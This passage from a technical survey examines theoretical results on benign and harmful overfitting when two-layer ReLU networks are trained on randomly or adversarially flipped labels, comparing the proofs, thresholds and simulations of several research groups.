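- **The gap is larger than about 2.9.** The margins then differ by at least 1.17, so the leading example has at most 31% of the other's loss weight. Even with 2.5 times as many active filters, it learns at less than 80% of the other's speed, and the gap narrows.

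Adding the 1.75 from all other contributions to 3.25 bounds the gap between the margins by 5. The statements in the proof depend on one another, since the filters stay active only if the loss weights are balanced, and the weights stay balanced only if enough filters are active. Kou and colleagues avoid circularity by proving these statements together by induction, using what holds at earlier training steps to prove what holds at the next.

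In this setting, memorisation protects the sign of the learned signal. A flipped example pulls the network strongly towards −μ only until the network fits its wrong label. The network can do this quickly through the example's noise vector ξᵢ, because ‖ξᵢ‖² is much larger than n‖μ‖². The example's loss weight is then small, and the wrong label has mostly changed noise coefficients, which have little influence on new inputs.

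### The signal coefficient keeps growing

The bound on the loss weights determines the sign of Δγ when p is small enough. In the worst case the bound allows, every flipped example has 148 times the loss weight of every clean example. Even then, the clean examples have the larger total weight if they outnumber the flipped ones by more than 148 to 1 among the examples that activate the filter.

Proposition 5.2 in the work of Kou and colleagues describes what follows for all filters, up to a final step T* that may be any polynomial in the size of the problem, divided by the learning rate:

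- The signal coefficient γ strictly increases. It starts at zero, so it never becomes negative.
- If an example's observed label matches the filter's class, its noise coefficient never decreases and stays below 4·log T*.
- If the label belongs to the other class, the noise coefficient is zero or negative but remains close to zero. Once the filter has moved far enough away from the noise vector, the ReLU outputs zero and the updates stop.
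- The ratio of γ to the sum of the positive noise coefficients stays of order SNR².

The last statement means that signal learning and memorisation grow together. The ratio can vary by a constant factor during training, but neither quantity can outgrow the other by more than that. A rough calculation gives its value at the start, when all loss weights are equal. About half the examples have a signal patch that activates a given filter, and their net effect on γ is proportional to (1 − 2p)·(n/2)·‖μ‖². About half the examples have the filter's label, and the noise vectors of about half of those activate it, so the positive noise coefficients together grow in proportion to (n/4)·σ²d. Dividing the two gives

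γ / Σρᵢ ≈ 2(1 − 2p)·SNR²,

with the sum taken over the positive coefficients. The factor 1 − 2p from the linear classifier appears again, so at p = 0.1 wrong labels initially reduce the learned signal by about a fifth relative to memorisation.

Cao and colleagues analyzed only the strongest filters. Their activation function raises the ReLU output to a power above 2, so filters that start with a stronger response learn faster and come to dominate. With an ordinary ReLU, every active filter has the same slope, so none pulls ahead in this way. A proof about the strongest filter would then not be enough to describe the network's output, which averages over all the filters.

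### Flips chosen by an adversary

The idea of bounding the ratio between examples' losses comes from Chatterji and Long's *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*. They explain it with an idealised case in which the training inputs are exactly perpendicular, so an update on one example doesn't affect the others and all the losses fall at the same rate. In high dimensions the inputs are close enough to perpendicular for the losses to fall at similar rates.

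Frei and colleagues extended the method to two-layer networks before Kou and colleagues adapted it to the ReLU. Frei and colleagues assume that the noise coordinates are independent with mean zero and meet technical conditions, which Gaussian noise with σ = 1 satisfies. Their theorem limits only the average flip rate, so an adversary could concentrate the errors in one class or on the inputs closest to the boundary between the classes.

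The activation function is a smoothed leaky ReLU. For negative inputs, a leaky ReLU has a small positive slope a instead of zero, and the smoothing removes the sharp corner at zero. Every example therefore changes every neuron's weights, so the proof doesn't have to track which neurons are active. The theorem uses Chatterji and Long's conditions on the signal strength, the dimension and the flip rate, and n must be at least of order log(1/δ). It also requires a learning rate at most of order 1/d² and initial weights small enough for the first training step to outweigh them.

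After enough steps, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the network fits every training label. For a sufficiently large constant C, its error against noisy labels is at most

p + 2·exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cd)).

The exponent in the bound contains the same quantity as the generalisation threshold. When the labels flip at random, no method can improve on this bound except in the exponent's constant.

The proof tracks the ratio of exp(−y·f(x)) between two examples, which is easier to follow from step to step than the ratio of their loss weights. After the first step, the network classifies every training example according to its observed label, and from then on the two ratios agree to within a factor of 2. If one example's loss weight becomes much larger than another's, its own gradient reduces the ratio at the next step. The other examples have too little influence to prevent this because the inputs are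 nearly perpendicular. The loss weights therefore stay within a constant factor of one another.

The bound on the loss weights also explains why it matters so little which labels the adversary flips. The bound applies to every example, so the combined weight of the flipped examples is at most their number times a constant multiple of the average weight. The adversary can choose which examples push the network towards −μ, but cannot give any of them much more weight than the rest.

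| | Frei and colleagues | Kou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Signal and noise added in one vector | Signal and noise in separate patches |
| Activation | Smoothed leaky ReLU | ReLU |
| Wrong labels | May depend on the input | Random, at a fixed rate |
| Neurons | Any number | At least of order log(n/δ) |
| Steps to reach training loss ε | Of order 1/ε² | Of order 1/ε |

### How few wrong labels the proofs allow

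Both theorems require the flip rate to be below a constant that they don't specify, but the constants in the proofs show how small it is. In Kou and colleagues' proof, the step showing that γ increases needs p < 1/(2(1 + e⁵)), or about 0.33%, and at least 8(1 + e⁵)²·log(8/δ) training examples. If a 1% chance of failure is allowed, that is about 1.2 million examples. Since d must exceed a large multiple of n², the dimension would have to be over a trillion.

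The corresponding limit on wrong labels for Frei and colleagues is lower. In their proof, a clean example may contribute with the small slope a while a flipped one contributes with the full slope, so the clean examples need a larger majority. With the smallest constants the proof allows, the limit is about 0.012% at a = 1, where the activation is linear, and about one wrong label in 62 million at a = 0.1.

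Kou and colleagues also measured the balance in a simulation with n = 20, d = 100, σ = 1, ‖μ‖ = 5 and p = 0.1. They trained a network with m = 10 for 100 steps, and the gap between the largest and smallest training margins never exceeded 6. With the same settings, the error against noisy labels fell to 0.1, the value for a network that has learned the true signal.

The simulation is well outside the theorem's conditions. Its n·SNR² is 5, whereas the theorem requires a value well below 1, and d = 100 is smaller than n² = 400. The observed balance suggests that the mechanism works under more conditions than the proof covers, but it does not confirm how the proof derives the sign. A gap of 6 allows loss weights to differ by a factor of e⁶, or about 400, and the worst-case argument would then guarantee the sign only for flip rates below about 0.25%. The network in the simulation still learned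 the right sign at a rate forty times as high.

The worst-case argument is so cautious because it compares the largest loss weight among the flipped examples with the smallest among the clean ones, while the sign depends on each group's total loss weight. At p = 0.1, the flipped examples outweigh the clean ones only if their average loss weight is more than nine times as large. The largest and smallest margins don't determine these averages, so plotting each group's average loss weight would have been a more direct test.

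The linear classifier with perpendicular noise vectors shows how different the two measures can be. In this model, an example's noise coefficient after long training is proportional to the sum of its loss weights over all steps. At p = 0.1, the ratio of the flipped examples' coefficients to the clean ones' was 1.25 at ‖μ‖ = 8 and about 4.6 at ‖μ‖ = 40, and it stays below the critical value of 9 however strong the signal. The ratio stays below (1 − p)/p for every p below 1/2, so the learned sign stays correct in this model at flip rates far above those in the network proofs.

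Even results on linear classifiers often require the flip rate p to be below a small unspecified constant. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) allows the noise to be stronger in some directions than in others, but its result for Gaussian data still has this requirement. The bound by Hashimoto and colleagues is more informative because it contains the factor 1/(1 − 2p)², which remains moderate until p is close to 1/2. A comparable bound for the ReLU network would have to control the average loss weights of clean and flipped examples separately.

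### Whether the noise vectors must be nearly perpendicular

The proofs also depend on high dimension, because memorising one example must not disturb the margins of the others. The cosine of the angle between two noise vectors is typically about 1/√d. Kou and colleagues add up the disturbances from all n examples as if they had the same sign. The total is then of order n/√d, which is why d must be much larger than n². If the signs were random, the disturbances would partly cancel and the total would be of order √(n/d). For n = 100 and d = 40,000, these estimates are 0.5 and 0.05. Requiring d to be much larger than n² may therefore be stricter than necessary, but proving this would require showing that the signs stay close to random during training.

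Wen and colleagues found a lasting error at a fixed d/n, which suggests that ordinary training does need some separation between examples. But a clean error above zero doesn't imply that the classifier has learned −μ. If the noise vectors are no longer nearly perpendicular, the classifier may therefore lose accuracy before it is at risk of learning the wrong sign.

Frei and colleagues left open whether a network with enough parameters could overfit benignly when there are more training examples than input dimensions. Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025) prove in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* that it can, at least for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. The dimension stays fixed while the number of examples grows, and the network still fits the noisy data with an excess error that tends to zero. Their starting weights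 combine ordinary random neurons with neurons that respond only to a small region of the sphere. These local neurons produce narrow spikes that fit the errors left at individual training points and hardly affect other inputs, much as a noise vector does in high dimensions. This separation depends on the special initialisation, so the result does not extend to a network that starts from ordinary random weights.

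## Weak signals and memorised noise

A signal coefficient can have the right sign but be too small for the network to generalise well. Kou and colleagues prove that when the signal is below the generalisation threshold, their ReLU network fits the training labels and has a positive γ in every filter, but misclassifies a substantial share of new examples.

### The theorem on both sides of the threshold

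Theorem 4.2, their main result, holds for any target ε > 0. With probability at least 1 − δ, gradient descent reaches a step at which:

1. The training loss is at most ε.
2. If n‖μ‖⁴ ≥ C₁σ⁴d, the error against noisy labels is at most p + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(C₂σ⁴d)).
3. If n‖μ‖⁴ ≤ C₃σ⁴d, the error against noisy labels is at least p + 0.1.

C₁, C₂ and C₃ are fixed constants, and the theorem does not cover the range between C₃ and C₁. Setting ε = 1/(4n) guarantees that the network fits every training label, including the wrong ones, because a single misfitted example would add at least (log 2)/n to the average loss. Both error bounds still hold at later steps, up to the final step T*, so longer training does not make up for a weak signal.

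Besides a high dimension and a low flip rate, the theorem requires ‖μ‖² to be at least a large constant times σ²·log(n/δ). A signal can meet this condition and still be below the threshold if d is large enough. In the running linear classifier example, with n = 100, d = 40,000 and σ = 1, the threshold is at about ‖μ‖ = 4.5. At ‖μ‖ = 4, a linear classifier pointing exactly along μ would misclassify only 0.003% of new examples. One step of gradient descent at p = 0.1 produces a classifier that misclassifies about 26% of them, because training mixes the signal with too much memorised noise.

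### Why a weak signal does not reverse the classifier

The third part of the theorem gives only a lower bound on the error, so it allows for a network that is wrong most of the time, but the sign of γ rules this out. Kou and colleagues show that once the network has fitted the training data, γ outweighs the random starting weights, so every positive filter leans towards μ and every negative filter towards −μ. This step of their proof does not depend on the generalisation threshold.

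The signal patch therefore always favours the true class. It adds s₊ > 0 in favour of "tiger" when the animal is a tiger, and s₋ > 0 in favour of "cat" when it is a cat. The noise patch adds a random amount g, which favours "tiger" when positive and "cat" when negative. The network gets a tiger wrong only if g ≤ −s₊, and a cat wrong only if g ≥ s₋. No value of g meets both conditions, so each noise vector can cause an error for at most one class. The classes are equally common and have the same noise distribution, so the clean test error e is at most 1/2.

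The proof of the lower bound shows that g is often large enough to overturn the signal. It has five steps:

1. Whenever g is larger in size than the signal's contribution, one of the two true labels would make the prediction wrong. The true label is a fair coin toss, so e is at least half the probability that g is this large.
2. Kou and colleagues construct a vector v by adding up the training noise vectors of one observed class and multiplying the sum by a small number. The filters of that class have memorised these vectors, so adding v to a new noise vector ξ changes the output noticeably.
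3. They compare g at four points: ξ, ξ + v, −ξ and −ξ + v. The changes caused by v add up to more than four times the largest value that g could have without overturning the signal. At one or more of the four points, g must therefore be large enough to do so.
4. The length of v is proportional to σ·√(n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d)). Below the threshold it is at most 0.06σ, and shifting Gaussian noise by so little changes the probability of any event by at most 0.03.
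5. The four points therefore have almost the same chance of producing a large g. Since at least one of them always does, the chance for ξ itself is at least 0.22, and e is at least 0.11.

Under the theorem's conditions, a weak signal leads to a clean test error between 0.11 and 0.5. On noisy test labels, the error is at least p + 0.11·(1 − 2p), which is at least p + 0.1 when p is below 1/22.

The true value can be much closer to 0.5 than the proof guarantees. For example, the linear classifier's error is 44% at ‖μ‖ = 2.

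### The simulation

Kou and colleagues tested the threshold with the same settings as in their simulation of balanced loss weights (n = 20, σ = 1 and p = 0.1), but varied the dimension from 100 to 1,100 and the signal strength from 1 to 11. The training loss always fell below 0.01. They then measured the error on 1,000 noisily labelled test examples.

One heatmap shows the test error, and a second shows only whether it exceeds 0.2. That cutoff is the theorem's bound, p + 0.1, and corresponds to a clean test error of 12.5%. The grid extends far to both sides of the threshold, with n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d) ranging from about 0.02 for the weakest signal in the highest dimension to about 2,900 for the strongest signal in the lowest.

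The theorem predicts that the signal strength needed for a low error grows as the fourth root of d, or by a factor of 1.8 over this grid. If success depended on the SNR alone, the factor would be 3.3. Kou and colleagues regard the heatmaps as support for their theory, but they do not report how fast the boundary rises, which would have been a sharper test.

The one case plotted in detail, ‖μ‖ = 5 and d = 100, is far above the generalisation threshold, with n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d) = 125, but it does not meet the theorem's condition on the dimension. No other case in the heatmap meets it either. Even with the condition's large constant set to 1, a 1% chance of failure and T* equal to the experiment's 100 steps, d would have to be above 80,000.

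### Failure without wrong labels

Gradient descent also fails to learn weak signals when every label is correct. Cao and colleagues found a similar threshold in the same two-patch model without label flips. Their activation function is max{0, z}^q with q above 2, and the signal is above the threshold when n‖μ‖^q exceeds (σ√d)^q, up to logarithmic factors. Gradient descent makes the training loss small on both sides of the threshold, but the test loss becomes small only above it and stays at a constant level below it.

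The exponent q comes from comparing how long the signal and the noise take to become large, given that larger coefficients grow faster with this activation. At the start of training, every example has a loss weight of about 1/2. All n examples push the filters along μ, but only one pushes them along any particular noise vector, so the growth rates are proportional to ‖μ‖² for the signal and σ²d/n for the noise. The filters' initial responses are proportional to ‖μ‖ and σ√d, respectively. The signal therefore takes a time proportional to 1/‖μ‖^q to become large, and the noise takes a time proportional to n/(σ√d)^q. The signal becomes large first if n‖μ‖^q is larger than (σ√d)^q.

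If the network learns the signal faster than the noise, the noise coefficients stay close to their starting level, and the network fits the training labels through the signal alone. It can do this only because the labels are correct, since a network that relied on the signal alone would misfit every flipped example. If the network learns the noise faster, it fits each label through that example's noise vector, and the loss weights shrink before γ has grown much beyond the size of the initial random weights.

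The required signal strength depends heavily on the choice of activation. The table applies each formula to the running example, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Activation | Condition for learning the signal | Approximate signal strength needed |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | n‖μ‖⁴ > σ⁴d | 4.5 |
| Squared ReLU | n‖μ‖² > σ²d | 20 |
| Cubed ReLU | n‖μ‖³ > (σ√d)³ | 43 |

With the ordinary ReLU, signal and noise grow in a fixed proportion, so the network still learns a small but useful γ even when it fits the data mostly through noise. With a higher power of the ReLU, the gap between them widens. If the noise grows faster, the signal stays near its starting value, even in cases where the ordinary ReLU would have learned a useful one.

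### A strong signal that the network learns late

A test error near 1/2 can also be temporary. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, studied data that no linear classifier can separate. Inputs of class +1 are scattered around μ₁ or −μ₁, and inputs of class −1 around μ₂ or −μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are perpendicular and equally long. This pattern resembles the logical operation "exclusive or" (XOR), in which neither input determines the answer alone. A small constant share of the training labels is wrong.

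"Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data" proves that a two-layer ReLU network fits every training label after a single step, including the wrong ones, while its clean test error is close to 1/2. The network continues to fit all the labels for up to √n steps, and its clean test error is close to zero from a step of order n^0.01 onwards. Researchers call this delayed jump from memorisation to generalisation "grokking".

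The delay comes from the form of the network after the first step, not from a weak signal. The starting weights are tiny compared with that step, and averaged over many neurons, the network's output is almost the same as that of a linear classifier whose weights are the average of y·x over the training set. With enough dimensions, this classifier fits every label through the noise. The contributions of μ₁ and −μ₁ to the average nearly cancel, as do those of μ₂ and −μ₂. The signal is strong because the theorem requires ‖μ‖² to be at least a constant times n^0.51·√d, where ‖μ‖ is the common length of μ₁ and μ₂. With σ = 1, this makes n‖μ‖⁴/d at least of order n², far above the generalisation threshold.

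The cancellation is not exact, because one cluster usually has slightly more training examples than its mirror image. If the cluster around μ₁ has more, the classifier leans towards μ₁. It then classifies nearly all new examples around μ₁ correctly and nearly all those around −μ₁ incorrectly. The overall error is 1/2, as it would be for random guessing, but the predictions are systematically reversed on part of the data.

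Further training breaks the symmetry between neurons. At the start, some positive neurons happen to respond to more examples around μ₁ than around −μ₁, after subtracting the mislabelled ones. These neurons move towards μ₁ at a steady rate, while other positive neurons move towards −μ₁. The negative neurons specialise in ±μ₂ and learn almost nothing along μ₁, because the pushes from the two clusters largely cancel. The proof again relies on balanced loss weights to limit the influence of the mislabelled examples. Here the weights must stay almost equal, so the guarantee ends at √n steps.

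Xu and colleagues ran 100 simulations with 200 training examples, 40,000 dimensions, 1,000 neurons and 5% wrong labels. Median test accuracy rose from about 50% after one step to 100%. With a step size 10,000 times smaller, the network took longer to fit the labels and to generalise. With 2,000 training examples in the same number of dimensions, median test accuracy was still near 90% after more than ten times as many steps. More data made the result worse, probably because the examples were no longer close enough to perpendicular for the network to memorise wrong labels harmlessly.

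### Flipping labels afresh at each step

In the XOR case, ordinary training eventually finds the signal. When memorised noise dominates the signal, changing the training procedure can help. Huang and colleagues flip each correct label with probability p, redrawing the flips at every step. With their squared ReLU, ordinary gradient descent fails when the SNR is below about 1/√n.

Their theorems require d to be at least of order n² and n‖μ‖²/σ², up to logarithmic factors. The flip rate must be below a small constant but above a constant times log(d)/√(mn), so that the number of flips stays close to its expected value. With probability at least 1 − d^(−1/4), fresh flips then lower the test error, at a suitable step, from at least 0.24 to at most

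2·exp(−Cd/n²)

for some positive constant C. This bound gets worse as n increases, because the network partly memorises every training example and each one adds some noise to its predictions on new inputs.

In the first stage of training, the loss weights are all near 1/2, and both the signal and the noise coefficients grow exponentially, with the noise coefficients much larger. Label flips begin to matter in the second stage, once the network fits the training examples through their noise vectors. When a well-fitted example keeps its correct label, its loss weight is small and the step adds little memorisation, but when the label flips, the network gives the new label a low probability, so the loss weight is large and the step removes a lot of memorisation.

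At p = 0.1, the two effects balance when the network's output favours the correct label by about 2.2. The loss weight is then 0.1 for the correct label, which appears 90% of the time, and 0.9 for the flipped label, which appears 10% of the time. With permanent labels, the effects do not balance, and the network can keep increasing its output on every training example.

The same balance also weakens the average push along μ, so it cannot by itself explain why the signal keeps growing. But each noise coefficient depends on the flips of one example and fluctuates strongly, while the signal coefficient averages over many examples and is much steadier. With the squared ReLU, both coefficients change in proportion to their current size. A rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves a quantity 1% smaller, so fluctuations hold back growth. An average push just strong enough to maintain the noise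 coefficients can therefore still increase the signal coefficient. Huang and colleagues also rely on averaging over examples to control the signal, and prove that the signal keeps growing exponentially while memorisation stays within a constant range.

They estimate that, for a suitable choice of final training loss, training with fresh flips needs on the order of 1/(n·SNR²) times as many steps as ordinary gradient descent needs to fit the labels. In the running example at ‖μ‖ = 2, that would be about a hundred times as many.

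The theorem requires no minimum signal strength. This is compatible with Giraud and Verzelen's result that no method can succeed far below the generalisation threshold, because their result applies to data in which signal and noise are added in one vector. In the two-patch model, one patch of every example is exactly μ or −μ, so a method that treats the patches separately can find the repeated vector even if it is very short. A linear classifier loses this advantage because it adds its responses to the two patches. Real images rarely contain exact repetitions, so the theorem may overstate how weak a signal the method can recover in practice.

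In experiments on artificial data with n = 200, d = 2,000, ‖μ‖ = 2, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.1, ordinary gradient descent brought the training loss close to zero but performed poorly on new examples. With fresh label flips, the training loss oscillated around 0.5 while the test accuracy rose steadily over 2,000 steps. Huang and colleagues also varied the SNR from 0.03 to 0.10 and n from 100 to 700, and fresh flips gave perfect test accuracy over a wider range of these settings than ordinary training did. The method still helped when they raised the flip rate to 0.3 and 0.4, above what the theorem allows.

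They also trained VGG-16, a deep image-recognition network, on 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. To weaken the signal, they added noise to the fine detail of the images. Flipping 20% of the labels at each step gave higher test accuracy than ordinary training at every noise level, and the advantage grew as the noise increased. A training set this small is easy to memorise, so the benefit may be smaller on a full dataset.

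### The objection from dimension

All of these guarantees require far more input dimensions than training examples. The table lists the main requirements, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Result | Required dimension |
|---|---|
| Kou and colleagues, ReLU | n² and n‖μ‖²/σ² |
| Cao and colleagues, higher powers of ReLU | m⁸n⁴ |
| Xu and colleagues, XOR data with σ = 1 | n²‖μ‖² |
| Huang and colleagues, fresh flips | n² and n‖μ‖²/σ² |

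Linear classifiers need a smaller d, but it must still be large relative to n. When the noise has σ = 1 in every direction, Kondo's theorem for noisy labels and a classifier with an intercept requires d to exceed a multiple of n^1.5.

Image datasets are far from these values. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so d is smaller than n. Wen and colleagues count a network's parameters instead of its input dimensions, but the ratio is still modest. They give figures of about a million training images for ImageNet and about ten million parameters for the ResNets they train on it. They acknowledge that it is unclear how the number of parameters in a linear model corresponds to that in a neural network.

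Their lower bound for linear classifiers shows why the ratio d/n matters. A version of the argument takes only a few lines. Suppose that a linear classifier w fits every label, so that y⟨w, x⟩ is positive on all pn flipped examples. For each of these, y·x equals −μ plus a noise vector. Averaging over the flipped examples leaves −μ plus an averaged noise vector with a length of about σ√(d/(pn)), and the inner product of w with this average must also be positive. The noise part must therefore outweigh ⟨w, μ⟩, which means that ⟨w, μ⟩ is less than ‖w‖·σ√(d/(pn)). Substituting this into the exact error formula gives

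e > Φ(−√(d/(pn))), approximately.

This bound holds for any signal strength, and it does not shrink as n grows if d/n stays fixed. But the error it guarantees may be very small. At d/n = 4 and p = 0.4 it is about 0.08%, whereas the rough calculation for perpendicular noise vectors gave an actual error of 34%. Wen and colleagues prove a bound of similar form that never exceeds 2.3%, so it shows that the error does not vanish but not that the error is large.

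Their simulations suggest the damage can be considerable. With ‖μ‖ = 40, σ = 1 and 40% wrong labels, linear classifiers trained to a perfect fit consistently overfitted, even in settings where theory predicts the harm will eventually disappear as d/n grows. Classifiers trained on clean labels did not overfit, and neither did the best classifiers from earlier in the noisy training runs.

Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, consider the opposite extreme, in which the dimension stays fixed while the number of examples grows. They study functions that fit noisy data exactly and are close to the smoothest possible. They measure smoothness with the Sobolev norm, which combines the size of a function with the size of its derivatives up to a certain order. They prove that if the norm is within a constant factor of the minimum, the excess error stays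 above a positive constant however many examples there are. The result covers a limited range of smoothness orders and applies to regression, where the labels are numbers and a perfect fit means matching them exactly.

A smooth function that passes through a wrong value must also be wrong in a small region around it. With n training points in a fixed number of dimensions, the volume of each such region shrinks in proportion to 1/n as neighbours get closer together, but the number of wrong points grows in proportion to n, so the total affected volume stays roughly constant. But in high dimensions, a new example is almost never close to a training example, so a network can memorise a wrong label without changing its prediction on the new example.

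This theorem does not describe gradient descent on neural networks, because gradient descent need not find a function close to the smoothest one. The specially initialised networks of Park and colleagues avoid the problem in fixed dimension because they fit wrong labels with very narrow spikes, which have large derivatives. Karhadkar and colleagues also cite a 2023 result by Kornowski and colleagues on two-layer networks trained on data where every point has the same true label but some labels are flipped. Overfitting was benign when d was at least of order n²·log n, but in one dimension the networks' error was neither close to the best possible nor as bad as guessing.

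## Strong signals and resistance to wrong labels

Once the signal strength exceeds the resistance threshold, the signal can outweigh the noise the network memorised from a mislabelled example. The network then predicts the example's true class instead of its observed label.

This makes the sign of the learned signal harder to guarantee, because the flipped examples' loss weights grow towards 1 while the clean examples' weights shrink towards zero. Kou and colleagues' proof that the loss weights stay balanced doesn't apply here, since it requires n·SNR² to be well below 1.

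### Where the two pulls balance

Suppose first that the network cannot memorise noise and that the signal is equally strong in every example (unequal strengths can change the sign). At p = 0.1, as calculated earlier, the signal margin s then settles near 2.2. For any flip rate, the clean and flipped examples pull equally hard when

(1 − p)/(1 + eˢ) = p·eˢ/(1 + eˢ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 + eˢ gives eˢ = (1 − p)/p, so the signal margin settles at s = log((1 − p)/p).

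| Flip rate p | Signal margin at balance | Average training loss at balance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67 |

Under the logistic loss, an output of size s gives the predicted class a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). At the balance, this probability equals 1 − p, the fraction of labels that are correct. The last column gives the lowest average loss a network can reach while treating flipped examples like clean ones.

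The left side of the equation minus the right side simplifies to 1/(1 + eˢ) − p, which is the net pull towards μ. It equals 1/2 − p at s = 0 and is larger for negative s, so when p is below 1/2, the flipped examples lose their advantage before s falls to zero. Only a very large training step could carry s past zero, and the following steps would push it back up.

### What memorisation changes

A network that can memorise noise does not stay at this balance, because it can also fit each wrong label through the example's noise vector. To see the effect on the sign, suppose the noise vectors are perpendicular, all clean examples behave alike, and all flipped examples behave alike. If memorised noise adds a to the margin of a clean example and b to the margin of a flipped one, the margins are a + γ and b − γ. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* proves that these formulas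 also hold in the two-layer ReLU network up to a small error, with each coefficient averaged over the filters of the relevant class.

At the start of training, all loss weights are 1/2, and γ grows (1 − 2p)·n·SNR² times as fast as b. The network therefore at first assigns flipped examples to their true class if n·SNR² exceeds 1/(1 − 2p), which is 1.25 at p = 0.1 and 5 at p = 0.4.

If the training steps are small, γ stays positive for any flip rate below 1/2:

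1. The clean examples always keep the larger margin. If the flipped examples caught up, all loss weights would be equal, so the clean majority would increase γ and the margins would separate again.
2. The flipped examples therefore always have the larger loss weight, and the network memorises more of their noise, so b is larger than a.
3. Since b − γ is smaller than a + γ, γ must be larger than (b − a)/2, which is positive.

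This argument holds for any signal strength. After long training, the margins on clean and flipped examples differ little relative to their size, and the coefficients approach the proportions of the smallest-norm linear classifier. At p = 0.1 and n·SNR² = 20, each unit of margin on a flipped example is 1.76 from the noise minus 0.76 from the signal. On a clean example, the noise contributes 0.24 and the signal 0.76.

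Real training examples are not all alike, and a proof for an actual network has to deal with the differences.

### Two stages in a ReLU network

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* gives such a proof for the network of Kou and colleagues. The proof assumes that n·SNR² and the flip rates stay at constant order as the problem grows, and that d exceeds a large multiple of n², up to logarithmic factors.

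The first stage lasts for a number of steps proportional to nm/(ησ²d). At its end, γ is larger in every filter than the noise coefficients that support the observed labels, and the network assigns every training example to its true class, so it fits all the clean labels and none of the flipped ones. The loss is at most log 2 on every clean example and at least log 2 on every flipped one, so a cutoff could separate them. The test error at this point is at most exp(−d/(C′n)) for some positive constant C′. The paper presents both results as support for discarding high-loss examples and stopping training early, although researchers disagree about how much early stopping helps.

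In the second stage, the training loss falls below any chosen target ε. The network still fits the clean examples, but for a constant share of the data, all with flipped labels, memorised noise outweighs the signal and the network predicts the wrong labels. If ε is below (log 2)/n, the network must fit every wrong label.

The proof that γ stays positive treats the stages separately. In the first stage, every loss weight lies between a constant C and 1. Even if all the clean examples had weight C and all the flipped ones had weight 1, γ would grow as long as p was below C/(1 + C), which is about 29% at C = 0.4. To show that γ also outgrows the noise, the proof limits p to one-fiftieth of that value, about 0.6%.

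During the second stage, the clean examples' loss weights can approach zero, so no such constant exists. γ may fall for a while, but each fall lowers the margins of the clean examples and raises those of the flipped ones. This narrows the gap between their loss weights until the clean majority outweighs the flipped minority and γ rises again. The paper requires a "sufficiently small" flip rate here but gives no figure. Based on the three-step argument for identical examples, the real limit may be much closer to 1/2.

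The proof also requires a stronger signal than necessary, with n·SNR² above about 4, compared with 1.25 in the idealised model at p = 0.1. One factor of two comes from bounding the flipped examples' loss weights by 1, although they start near 1/2. Another comes from allowing every filter to respond to an example's noise, even though only about half do. The paper's worked example covers n·SNR² from 5.24 to 5.49, but ending the first stage earlier would allow stronger signals.

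### Simulations and photographs

The researchers tested the two stages on artificial data with n = 100, d = 2,000, σ = 1, ‖μ‖ = 20 and a 10% flip rate, which gives n·SNR² = 20. They trained the network for 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. At first, the largest signal coefficient in any filter was well above the largest noise coefficient, and accuracy on the flipped examples, measured against their observed labels, dropped to zero. Later, the noise coefficients of the flipped examples overtook the signal, and accuracy on those examples gradually rose. When the researchers trained on correct labels only, the signal coefficient stayed ahead throughout.

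These settings are outside the theorem's conditions because d is smaller than n² = 10,000, but the order of events matches the theory. The plots show the largest coefficient among the filters, while the network's prediction depends on averages over them. Because about half the filters memorise any given noise vector, the largest noise coefficient should be about twice the average, so the plotted curves should cross before the network starts to predict the wrong labels. Simulations with other signal strengths and flip rates showed the same two stages.

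The researchers also flipped 20% of the labels on CIFAR-10's photographs of airplanes and automobiles, then trained a VGG network on them. Accuracy on the mislabelled images again fell before rising to 100%. For some of these images, the researchers used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part of an image contributes to a prediction. At epochs 1 and 41 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the SHAP maps highlighted the wings of airplanes and the outlines of cars. At epochs 81 and 121, the maps were messy and included contributions from the background. This fits a shift from signal to noise, although a few maps are weaker evidence than the accuracy curves.

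### Whether the harm lasts

By the same theorem, the test error is at least half the smaller of the two classes' flip rates once the training loss has converged. At p = 0.1 this bound is 5%, and it does not shrink as n and d grow. This appears to conflict with Hashimoto and colleagues' result that overfitting in linear classifiers can be benign even above the resistance threshold.

The paper attributes the difference between its results and those of Kou and colleagues mainly to its stronger signal, but its choice of test data also matters. Each test input contains the true signal in one patch and ξᵢ + ζ in the other, where ξᵢ is a noise vector picked at random from the training set and ζ is fresh noise. The reused vectors represent spurious features, such as backgrounds, that occur in both training and test images but have no causal connection with the class.

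The lower bound comes entirely from these reused vectors. Suppose a test image shows a tiger and reuses the noise vector of a tiger that was mislabelled as a cat. To fit the wrong label, the network had to memorise that vector as evidence for "cat" that outweighs the signal, so it classifies the new tiger as a cat. A share p of the reused vectors comes from flipped examples, and about half of those have the same true class as the test image, which gives an error of p/2.

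With only fresh noise, the result could be very different. For the linear classifier with perpendicular noise vectors, the simulation's values (n = 100, d = 2,000, ‖μ‖ = 20, p = 0.1) give a clean test error below one in ten million. This figure is rough because d is only 20 times n, but it is so far below 5% that the reused vectors are the more likely source of lasting harm in this setting. The theorem shows that memorised labels cause errors when the memorised noise recurs, but it doesn't establish whether they also cause errors with fresh noise.

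The simulations do not settle the matter, because they track only coefficients and training accuracy. The CIFAR-10 experiment did measure accuracy on separate test images, which was consistently lower than for a network trained on correct labels. Memorisation in the second stage can't be the only reason, since the gap was already there earlier in training. The experiment is also far from the high-dimensional setting, because the two classes have 10,000 training images and d is therefore below n. The lasting damage that Wen and colleagues found in linear classifiers at a fixed d/n can occur even when no noise vector recurs.

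### Hinge loss

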